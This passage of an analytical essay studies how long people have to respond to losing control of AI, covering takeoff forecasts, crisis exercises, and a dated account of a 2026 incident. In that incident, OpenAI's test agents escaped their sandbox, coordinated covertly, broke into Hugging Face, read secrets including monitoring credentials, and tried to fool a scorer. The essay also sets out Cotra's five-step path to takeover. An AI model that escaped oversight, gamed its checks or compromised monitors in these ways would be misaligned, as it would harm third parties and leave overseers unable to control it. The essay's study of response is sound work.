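The company's 23-day response is too slow once research runs about 16 times as fast as before (365 ÷ 23). If it could respond in five days, it would keep up until research was 73 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's estimates amount to a 60% chance that research will average more than 3 times its old rate for up to a year, and a 20% chance that it will average more than 10 times.

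Rules with fixed deadlines become less useful in the same way. California's 15-day limit for reporting ordinary incidents was written for research at about today's speed. If research moved 30 times faster, officials could receive a report about a system that was already out of date by the equivalent of 450 days of progress at today's speed.

But not every window shrinks with research speed. A developer trying to remove unauthorised copies of an AI system needs to know how fast they spread. If *T* is the number of days in which the copies double, a delay multiplies them by:

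> 2<sup>*d*/*T*</sup>

If the number of copies doubles every week, a 23-day delay leaves about ten times as many to find, while an 11.5-day delay leaves about three times as many. If it doubles every day, 23 days would in theory multiply the number by about eight million, though the copies would run out of suitable hardware long before that. Copying could be this fast even if AI research had stopped, since a copy needs only a computer to run on.

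The window for reversing a loss of control stays open longest when the means of doing so depend on physical infrastructure. Better algorithms do not make concrete set faster, and an AI system that needs its own power supply cannot have one until someone builds it. For years, a 23-day delay in cutting the electricity might make no difference, provided the people who control the power are still willing to cut it.

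People can stop a system in hours or days, but correcting one that has the wrong goals could take far longer. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo expects solving the alignment problem to take more than a year, because some failures stay hidden until it is too late and researchers may have to restart training several times. In a takeoff that lasts months, people can therefore correct such a system only if they first stop the research and keep it stopped.

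### A fast and a slow timetable

The following timetables start when a company first has an automated coder. In the fast case, superintelligence arrives after one year, and Lifland gives a 30% chance that it takes a year or less. In the slow case, it takes ten years, which is close to Lifland's 80th percentile. The total lengths come from these forecasts, but the division into phases is illustrative.

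| Phase | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Months 0–3: the company uses the AI mainly on its own research, at about 3 times the old rate | Years 0–3: AI spreads through many companies, and research speeds up only modestly |
| Entrenchment | Months 3–6: AI also chooses the experiments, at about 10 times the old rate | Years 3–6: organisations stop training people for the work that AI does |
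| Resource consolidation | Months 6–12 for money and computing power, but years for robots and power stations | Years 6–10: automated factories spread and then double every year or two |
| Disempowerment | Possibly from month 12 | After year 10, if at all, perhaps with no clear date |

A 23-day response would take up a quarter of the fast deployment phase but only about 2% of the slow one. In the fast case, the company's own staff would have to notice most problems, since few outsiders would have used the new system. In the slow case, legislators would have time to pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one.

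Both timetables begin with some dependence already in place. By definition, the company would rather lose all its human engineers than its AI, so it is already reluctant to stop using the system, which is one way to regain control. In the fast case, this dependence may stay inside one or two companies, and a government could shut the system down without closing any hospitals. In the slow case, the dependence has years to spread to hospitals, banks and ministries. A longer window can therefore make a shutdown much more disruptive.

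During resource consolidation in the fast case, the AI system could get money and computing power within months, but robots and power stations would take years. *AI 2027* includes such a gap, with more than two years between the point of no return and the takeover. Lifland told AXRP that the AI waits mainly to be sure it can survive without people, and added that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. If people noticed what was happening during such a gap, physical interventions might still work.

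A slow takeoff leaves more time, but competition makes that time harder to use. Binder points out that when an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Leaders deciding whether to pause their country's factories to check who really controlled them would expect rivals to pull ahead during the pause.

### When takeoff might begin

Experts disagree about when takeoff will start at least as much as about how fast it will be. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

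Most members of a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait. They estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile, even though Kokotajlo's concerns one kind of work, the panel's concerns nearly all office work, and Christiano's concerns a disaster that could come before AI had mastered every occupation. Someone who accepted both Kokotajlo's date and the panel's would have to believe that AI would take about two decades to go from automating its own research to outperforming professionals at nearly all office work, which is slower than even Lifland's 80th percentile for reaching superintelligence.

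The wording of a question can also change the answer by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Those are nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

Modellers, by contrast, have detailed views but keep changing them. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they had expected. The next update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Each of the two large revisions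 shifted the dates by more time than the whole takeoff lasts in the fast case.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives one reason for this instability, which is a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The project had been extrapolating METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

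The AI Futures Project has since added forecasts based on coding uplift and company revenue, and found that all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes some reassurance from this, but the agreement would mean more if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The team admits that it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its existing views. More reassuringly, the project has checked *AI 2027* against events, and estimates that AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

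Subtracting one of these median dates from another does not give the length of the window. At the time of the AXRP interview, Lifland's medians for an automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at everything were three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between the two milestones was only 1.25 years. The gap between the medians is larger because both forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

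The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates leave out any deliberate slowdown, so they show how long people would have if they did nothing to gain more time.

A takeoff that starts late might still be fast. In the model, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster because the same assumptions about AI's usefulness speed up both stages, but Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern holds. If automated research arrives late, the computing power companies have built up by then could make the takeoff extremely fast, as it would if Plan A collapsed.

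### Why slow windows close less visibly

Suppose that AI research speeds up by 25% every year for ten years. It then runs about nine times as fast as at the start, so it advances as much during a 23-day response as it would have in 214 days at the original rate. But no year looks very different from the one before, so a regulator who compared each year only with the last would never find a reason to change the reporting deadline.

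The early economic signs could mislead people too. Binder expects the first years of an automation boom to raise the prices of physical goods and bring idle factories back into use. While robots were still scarce, companies might hire more people for factory work. A government watching employment could conclude that workers were still as necessary as before, while companies built the machines that would replace them.

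The tests used to measure AI progress may also stop working before a slow takeoff ends. METR's time-horizon test becomes much more expensive as the tasks get longer, because people have to do them first for comparison. In 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have to abandon the test by 2027, just when it would be most useful to know whether progress was accelerating. According to 80,000 Hours, the benchmark had saturated by July 2026, and it was already hard to tell whether progress was accelerating.

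Fast takeoffs can be just as hard to see as slow ones from outside the company where they happen. But a ninefold change within months would be obvious to the staff, and some of them might say so. If the same change took ten years, many of the people who remembered how the work used to be done would have left.

Lifland said on AXRP that slow takeoffs feel less pressing because people can do something about them later. This is a sensible way for a small research group to choose its projects. But a government could give the same reason for waiting in every year of a slow takeoff, and the reason would become a little weaker each year.

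## What crisis exercises show about response time

Takeoff models estimate how long people could still reverse a loss of control over AI, but not how long they would take to respond. No government has yet faced a large-scale loss of control, so much of the evidence on response comes from tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts play the people in charge and react to a crisis as a facilitator reveals it.

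RAND runs a series of such exercises called Infinite Potential. Girven, a member of the team, reports 52 runs in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

### The Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency, one of its scenarios, about AI agents that nobody controls, four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players had two hours and no preparation.

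In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories, and their motives are unknown. So by the time the players hear of the agents, entrenchment is well advanced and resource consolidation has started.

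In every run, the players spent much of the first turn trying to work out who was behind the attack. They could not tell from the briefing whether it was a human attacker or an AI acting alone, and the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had done it, players saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A wrong guess could therefore do more harm than wasting time, since a government that had threatened China for a week might find China unwilling to help afterwards.

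The players found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. They could respond sooner with these measures because they wouldn't need to identify the attacker first. This could matter a great deal if the agents were copying themselves. If their number doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week spent identifying the attacker.

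#### No plan for a shutdown

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they had no plan or tool for doing so. They did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. Private companies own most of the equipment, and much of it may come from abroad. Lacking a better guide, the players started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but they still did not know what to disconnect first. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, because a compromised robot might not respond to a remote command.

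The players also worried about the significant social and economic damage they expected from their emergency measures, and asked for estimates that nobody had ready. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm would be manageable. The exercises are consistent with this but do not test it, because no group had such an estimate. Despite their worry about the damage, fear of further attacks made players more willing to accept aggressive and disruptive action.

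In the second turn, the players wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which RAND has examined in a separate study of physical countermeasures. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks it would need to coordinate anything. In every run, at least some players also wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the attack. That may be sensible, but it would make people more dependent on AI during a crisis that AI had caused.

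#### What two hours can measure

These results show what people would lack in an emergency much better than how long they would take to respond. Smith and colleagues don't record how many minutes any group needed to agree, or what each group finally recommended to the president. The designers scripted the week between turns and chose to tell players at the end of it who had attacked them. In a real case, identifying the attacker might take months. Actual response times have to come from real events, such as the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

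The players were also more ready to suspect an AI than real officials might be, because they had come to an exercise about advanced AI. A committee meeting to discuss a blackout might take days to consider that an AI could be responsible.

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former members of government, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations. One run had a single official and nine junior analysts, and only the last consisted entirely of officials. The findings that recurred in all four runs, such as the lack of a shutdown plan, are therefore more convincing than those that came up in one or two.

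The Viral Uplift scenario, another in the series, also led to proposals for earlier warning, including better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

### Agreeing that there is a crisis

Robot Insurgency opens with 26 deaths, so nobody has to argue about whether it is an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, that began with a less obvious emergency. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had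 few safety limits and that anyone could download.

This is misuse rather than loss of control, but the officials had to make similar decisions. They spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem. They could not assess the model independently, so they relied on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the risk. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting a failure and damaging a business the state had promoted.

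The second turn then removed the option the players had been discussing. A government can press a company to restrict its own model, but this does not affect another model that people have already downloaded. Players considered international cooperation necessary but found the negotiations too slow.

A threshold agreed beforehand would have saved some of this time. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) counts an event as an AI catastrophe if the likely death toll is in the dozens or higher, or if the likely damage runs into billions of dollars. This definition matches the most severe tier of China's disaster relief plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The first attack in Robot Insurgency would probably qualify, but by then the agents were already inside water and power systems. A trigger based on unauthorised copies of a model could start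 the response earlier, but with more false alarms.

A government may be slow to coordinate its response even when it agrees it faces a crisis. A policy brief by the US think tank FDD (2026) describes a NATO exercise with simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks. Some teams took part from Poland and others remotely from their home countries. They had trouble coordinating across time zones, and government ministries tended to "work beside each other but not with each other". This is useful evidence because people responding to a real emergency would also be in different places.

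The choice of attacker in these exercises also matters. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise, run by the think tank CSIS, in which members of the US Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Preparing for that threat is reasonable, but officials who mostly practise against states may blame a state by default when the attacker is an AI, and so reject the cooperation they need.

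### Games that begin before the emergency

The AI Futures Project uses its own game to explore the months before superintelligence. It has run the game more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page, with players including congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built AI that is better at coding than any human and China has stolen the weights.

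Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments do little and the leading company ends up with the power. Every game includes cyberattacks, and a few include a world war. The project starts its games in April 2027 partly because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then. The games therefore assume that people miss the earliest and easiest chances to intervene, so they can't be evidence that people would miss them.

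Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in one session, writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that each half-hour round stands for a few months. If that means three months, each minute of play represents three days, and California's 15-day reporting deadline would pass in five minutes. Players may learn what it is like to be rushed, but their pace is weak evidence of how quickly a real committee would decide.

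Dice determined the AI's values, and Adler got a system that was not evil but would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose. As Adler admits, a real superintelligence would think of better plans than a human player can, so the game may make an AI look easier to stop than it would be. It could also make an AI look too hard to stop, if players are easier to persuade than politicians, who have advisers and must answer to voters.

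The designers' assumptions about who is in charge can also decide the result. In one run, a competent US president who feared an AI takeover led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had the same fear, but the United States and its leading company did not, and the AI systems won easily. China had little to offer a country that was ahead, and play began only about nine months before superintelligence. The American companies' safety tests mainly checked for blatant misbehaviour, so they did not detect the AI's goal of gaining power. Two runs are too few to show how likely either outcome is, but they illustrate that noticing a danger in time is of limited use to a government that lacks the leverage to act.

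Intelligence Rising, a board game that Gruetzemacher helped create, covers an earlier stage, the race between countries and companies to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, and the creators could not shorten it to less than about three. Facilitators had run 43 games over four years by then. The game is suited to studying why rivals pass up early chances to slow down, but it doesn't test how fast they would respond to an alarm.

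Slow losses of control are especially hard to simulate in an exercise. Players in a crisis game know that something is about to go wrong, so the game leaves out the time people would take to notice the problem, which is most of the delay in these cases. A four-hour session can skip ahead ten years, but it can't reproduce living through those years with no particular reason to worry.

### Preparing for the three parts of the delay

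A 2025 RAND study of emergency preparedness by a different team divides the problem into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. These correspond closely to the time people take to notice, decide and act. RAND found gaps in all three areas.

| Stage | Part of the response delay | Main gaps | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time to notice | No agreement on the warning signs; developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves | A shared definition, better tests and tracking of computing resources |
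| Escalation | Time to decide | No clear threshold for an emergency response; companies' safety frameworks differ | Escalation protocols, regular exercises, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers |
| Containment and mitigation | Time to act | Ordinary cybersecurity may be insufficient; containment may fail if the AI already controls significant resources | Fast, flexible containment measures, more research and better security for model weights |

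The European exercises suggest that the escalation gap remained a year later, because officials had no agreed threshold to apply. There has been some progress elsewhere. IST's warning levels are an attempt to agree on what to look for, but their criteria leave important cases unclear. California's reporting rules match another of RAND's recommendations, though the study may not have prompted them.

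Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework covers containment but deliberately omits detection, on the grounds that a response should work even when detection is poor. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic mechanisms for accidental losses of control and a planned series of increasingly severe measures against an AI that intentionally resists. In Robot Insurgency, however, players could not tell whether an attack was accidental or intentional. Responders may therefore need a first step that suits both cases, such as isolating the affected data centre, before they know which plan to follow.

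AI companies hold exercises too. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that OpenAI told Axios its teams work through a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. Executives expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. But according to Curi, the industry's planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that would follow. This political preparation is reasonable, but it does not help anyone contain the incident in its first hours.

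The US government may have made more progress than it has disclosed. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". Secrecy can keep a plan from an attacker, but it can also prevent the power companies and network operators who would have to carry out a shutdown from seeing the plan and practising it.

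## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, date by date

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates for the incident come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI turns off some safeguards for such tests to find out the most a model could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using in a more restricted form.

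### Early signs in May and June

The trouble started in training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared internal service to ask whether any other agent had it. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes, and they gradually turned the service into an improvised message board. Staff could have paused the training with little disruption, but nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that anyone had seen the messages yet.

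By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. This was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in, which came more than six weeks later. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company was still reviewing how this happened when it published its findings.

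The delay also affected the next model. OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which the programmer Willison (2026) compiled from a talk by the company. This model could read the messages that earlier agents had left. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their limits, and that they did so more often as training went on.

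On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Perhaps the activity did not alarm them because the run was a test of hacking. If so, better monitoring would not have helped, because the responders already had the important facts.

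By 4 July, the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

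By the first minutes of 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

### The break-in and the search for its source

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, according to noze's summary of its timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Checking each action for one minute would have taken a person 12 days without a break.

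The break-in began on Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected it "earlier this week". That probably means Monday 13 July at the earliest, about two days after the first breach. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

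After noticing the attack, Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. AI helped it flag the attack and analyse the attackers' log in hours instead of the usual days. The first commercial models the company tried blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

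Hugging Face could defend its servers, but it could not stop the agents at their source because it did not know whose they were. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Some measures made sense whoever the attacker was, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, and Hugging Face could take them a week before anyone identified the attacker.

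It is unclear how much these steps did to end the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. The investigators do not know why so many runs stopped then, so some of the apparent containment may have been luck.

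Other agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, the company's monitoring tool raised another alert, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. An attacker that wanted to stay hidden might have used those credentials to try to disable the tool, so even a response this fast could be too slow against a system with this much access.

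In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which is how the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

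Securing the model itself took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked their weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family. OpenAI needed nine days after containment to find every version on its own computers, even though the model was not known to be hiding any.

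### Where the 69 days went

OpenAI contained the agents 69 days after their first message and 23 days after the June alert. Someone could have intervened at each stage:

| Date | Lever still open | Who held it | What happened | Days until containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Pause the training run | OpenAI's research staff | Nobody is known to have seen the messages | 69 |
| 26 May | Pause the run and warn the security leaders | The team that noticed | The leaders in July did not know what it had seen | 55 |
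| 27 June | Stop the test | OpenAI, advised by its on-call staff | The staff judged this unnecessary | 23 |
| 7 July | Keep the tests switched off | Leaders of OpenAI's response | They did not understand the role of the messages | 13 |
| 8–10 July | Stop the test before the break-in | OpenAI | Its monitors for AI reasoning were not running on these tests | 10–12 |
| 11–13 July | Shut the agents out of the servers | Hugging Face | It acted, probably from 13 July | 7–9 |
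| 16 July | Check whether its own agents were responsible | OpenAI | It had not connected the attack with its tests | 4 |
| 19 July | Stop the tests | OpenAI | It began to do so after five and a half hours | 1 |

To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI had to stop the agents before 11 July, 60 days after the first message. It stopped them on day 69, nine days too late. OpenAI had longer to regain control of the agents, since stopping the runs still worked on day 69. Nobody knows how much longer that would have worked.

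Nobody at OpenAI noticed the problem for 14 days. Another 54 days, more than three-quarters of the total, passed between the first sighting and the alert that finally led to action. The company then contained the agents in about a day. Even if someone had seen the first message immediately, the response would still have taken about 55 days unless the company had also handled the information better.

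The agents' speed was therefore not the main reason the early levers failed. If the agents had worked twice as fast after the June alert, they might have reached Hugging Face in seven days instead of 14, but staff could still have stopped the run on the day of the alert.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved these monitors after studying what the agents had done, so they can recognise this attack more easily than the next one. The June alert also shows that people may see a problem and let it continue.

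Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders in June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the run if the company had classed the alert among the most severe.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided the work and passed on what they learned, so the group could continue a project after individual runs ended.

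In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained them honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

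The test itself contributed to this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join in.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or wrong, but most went ahead. One hesitated until another agent gave it a "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. The model's training had therefore left some limits on its behaviour, but they were weak in a group where most agents had already crossed them.

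### Phase and grade

The incident took place mainly in the deployment phase. The agents were doing a job OpenAI had given them, on OpenAI's computers, and the company could end their runs at any time. OpenAI's report describes no theft of model weights. The company had lost effective oversight of the runs, but it had started them itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment.

The incident also showed early signs of the next two phases. The agents created administrator accounts and left material that later agents could use to regain access. This is a mild form of entrenchment, and it helps explain why OpenAI had to start rebuilding a whole group of machines after 19 July. The agents also used other companies' servers and storage without consent, which resembles resource consolidation. But these gains would have been of little use to the agents if OpenAI had stopped running the models.

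On Apollo's scale, the incident was probably a deviation, the grade for easily contained harm costing less than $1.4 billion. Nobody has published a total cost. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He was not estimating the damage, but a $100 million loss would score 54, well below the grade's upper limit of about 62. The total would be higher if it included OpenAI's delayed research, since the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It is debatable whether the cost of pausing a run as a precaution should count as harm.

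"Easily contained" describes the incident less well. OpenAI's repairs in early July kept agents off the internet for only about two days, and the second attempt needed people from across the company. A score based on cost alone would understate how hard these agents were to remove.

### Cotra's path from this incident to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has argued in a personal capacity that the incident was a major warning and may be the last one this clear. Six months earlier, the cheating that researchers knew about involved single agents editing tests or looking up hidden answers. Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than 50% of the way from that cheating to a full AI takeover, meaning that far more agents had cooperated, for longer, on more ambitious and deceptive projects.

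Another jump of the same size might lead agents to try to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. Cotra expects events could then unfold as follows:

1. Agents establish a lasting rogue deployment inside the company.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that might reveal it.
3. The company goes on training more capable models, which the agents recruit and try to align with the group's interests.
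4. The company hands more of its work to these models, until they control both the company and the development of future AI.
5. Governments and militaries have come to depend on the same systems, so the group can seize physical power.

In late August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. The forecast covers only capability, not whether agents will take that step by then or whether a takeover would follow on the same schedule. It will also be hard to check, because if nobody has found a rogue deployment by March, there may be none, or one may be well hidden.

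Two details of the incident make the third step more believable. The model that drove the attack was in training while agents were still using the first message board. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Access and habits passed from one set of agents to another, although there is no evidence in either case of a plan to recruit a successor.

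The main reason to doubt Cotra's estimate is that these agents were trying to get high test scores, not to stay in power. They directed their concealment at the automated scorer and discussed it openly in reasoning that people could read. OpenAI stopped them within about a day of deciding to do so. To complete Cotra's remaining steps, agents would have to hide for months from people who were looking for them and deliberately influence how a company trains its next model. These agents did neither, and no scale exists on which the incident could be half the distance.

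The agents wanted only a test score, but that did not keep them within narrow limits. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and information for the group. Others risked failing their tasks so that the group could learn something. Cotra also points out that the same skills could serve agents that wanted to deceive people. Agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, though the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot.

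The security engineer Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI tested models trained to find weaknesses, but the test environment was not built to hold hostile code, and all the agents could reach a shared service with network access. This criticism is fair and suggests that companies could prevent many similar incidents with well-known methods. But the agents' abilities also matter, because the agents found previously unknown flaws at both OpenAI and Hugging Face and cooperated without instructions from any person.

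### What outsiders were able to check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They praise the company for answering questions and for sharing more than a thousand full transcripts. They got much better data on the later visits and substantially revised their findings as a result.

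OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who explain in a footnote that it also allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text. They could not question the main model. There was also far too much material for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught Sol making errors, and cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose.

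The agreed scope was a bigger limitation for judging how fast people respond. It covered 26 June to 13 July and left out OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators therefore did not check the 69-day or 23-day figures, which are based on OpenAI's own account. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the main findings, but it was working for OpenAI's side.

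Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Any investigator who needs a company's invitation has some reason to be gentle with it. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues say they worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

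Critics had asked for more openness before OpenAI and the investigators agreed on these terms. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details of the attack. The next day, Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. The two August reports partly met this demand, but 30 excerpts are a small sample of more than a thousand transcripts. Public authorities may obtain more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

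### The limits of a single case

The incident shows that a leading AI company can take weeks to act on a warning that its own staff have seen, but not how often this happens. It became public partly because the agents crashed a service, set off alerts and broke into a company that reported the attack. If they had been quieter and done less damage, outsiders might never have learned of it. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models also hacked real systems during tests, but the three companies could differ greatly in how they detect and respond to such incidents.

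These dates also can't be used to predict how long people would have to stop a system determined to resist. The agents never seriously tested OpenAI's ability to end their runs. They also worked under unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards and very large allowances for reasoning. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. That is reassuring about the products OpenAI sells, but less so about the unreleased models inside AI companies, where Cotra expects a rogue deployment to start.

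## How visible the early phases are

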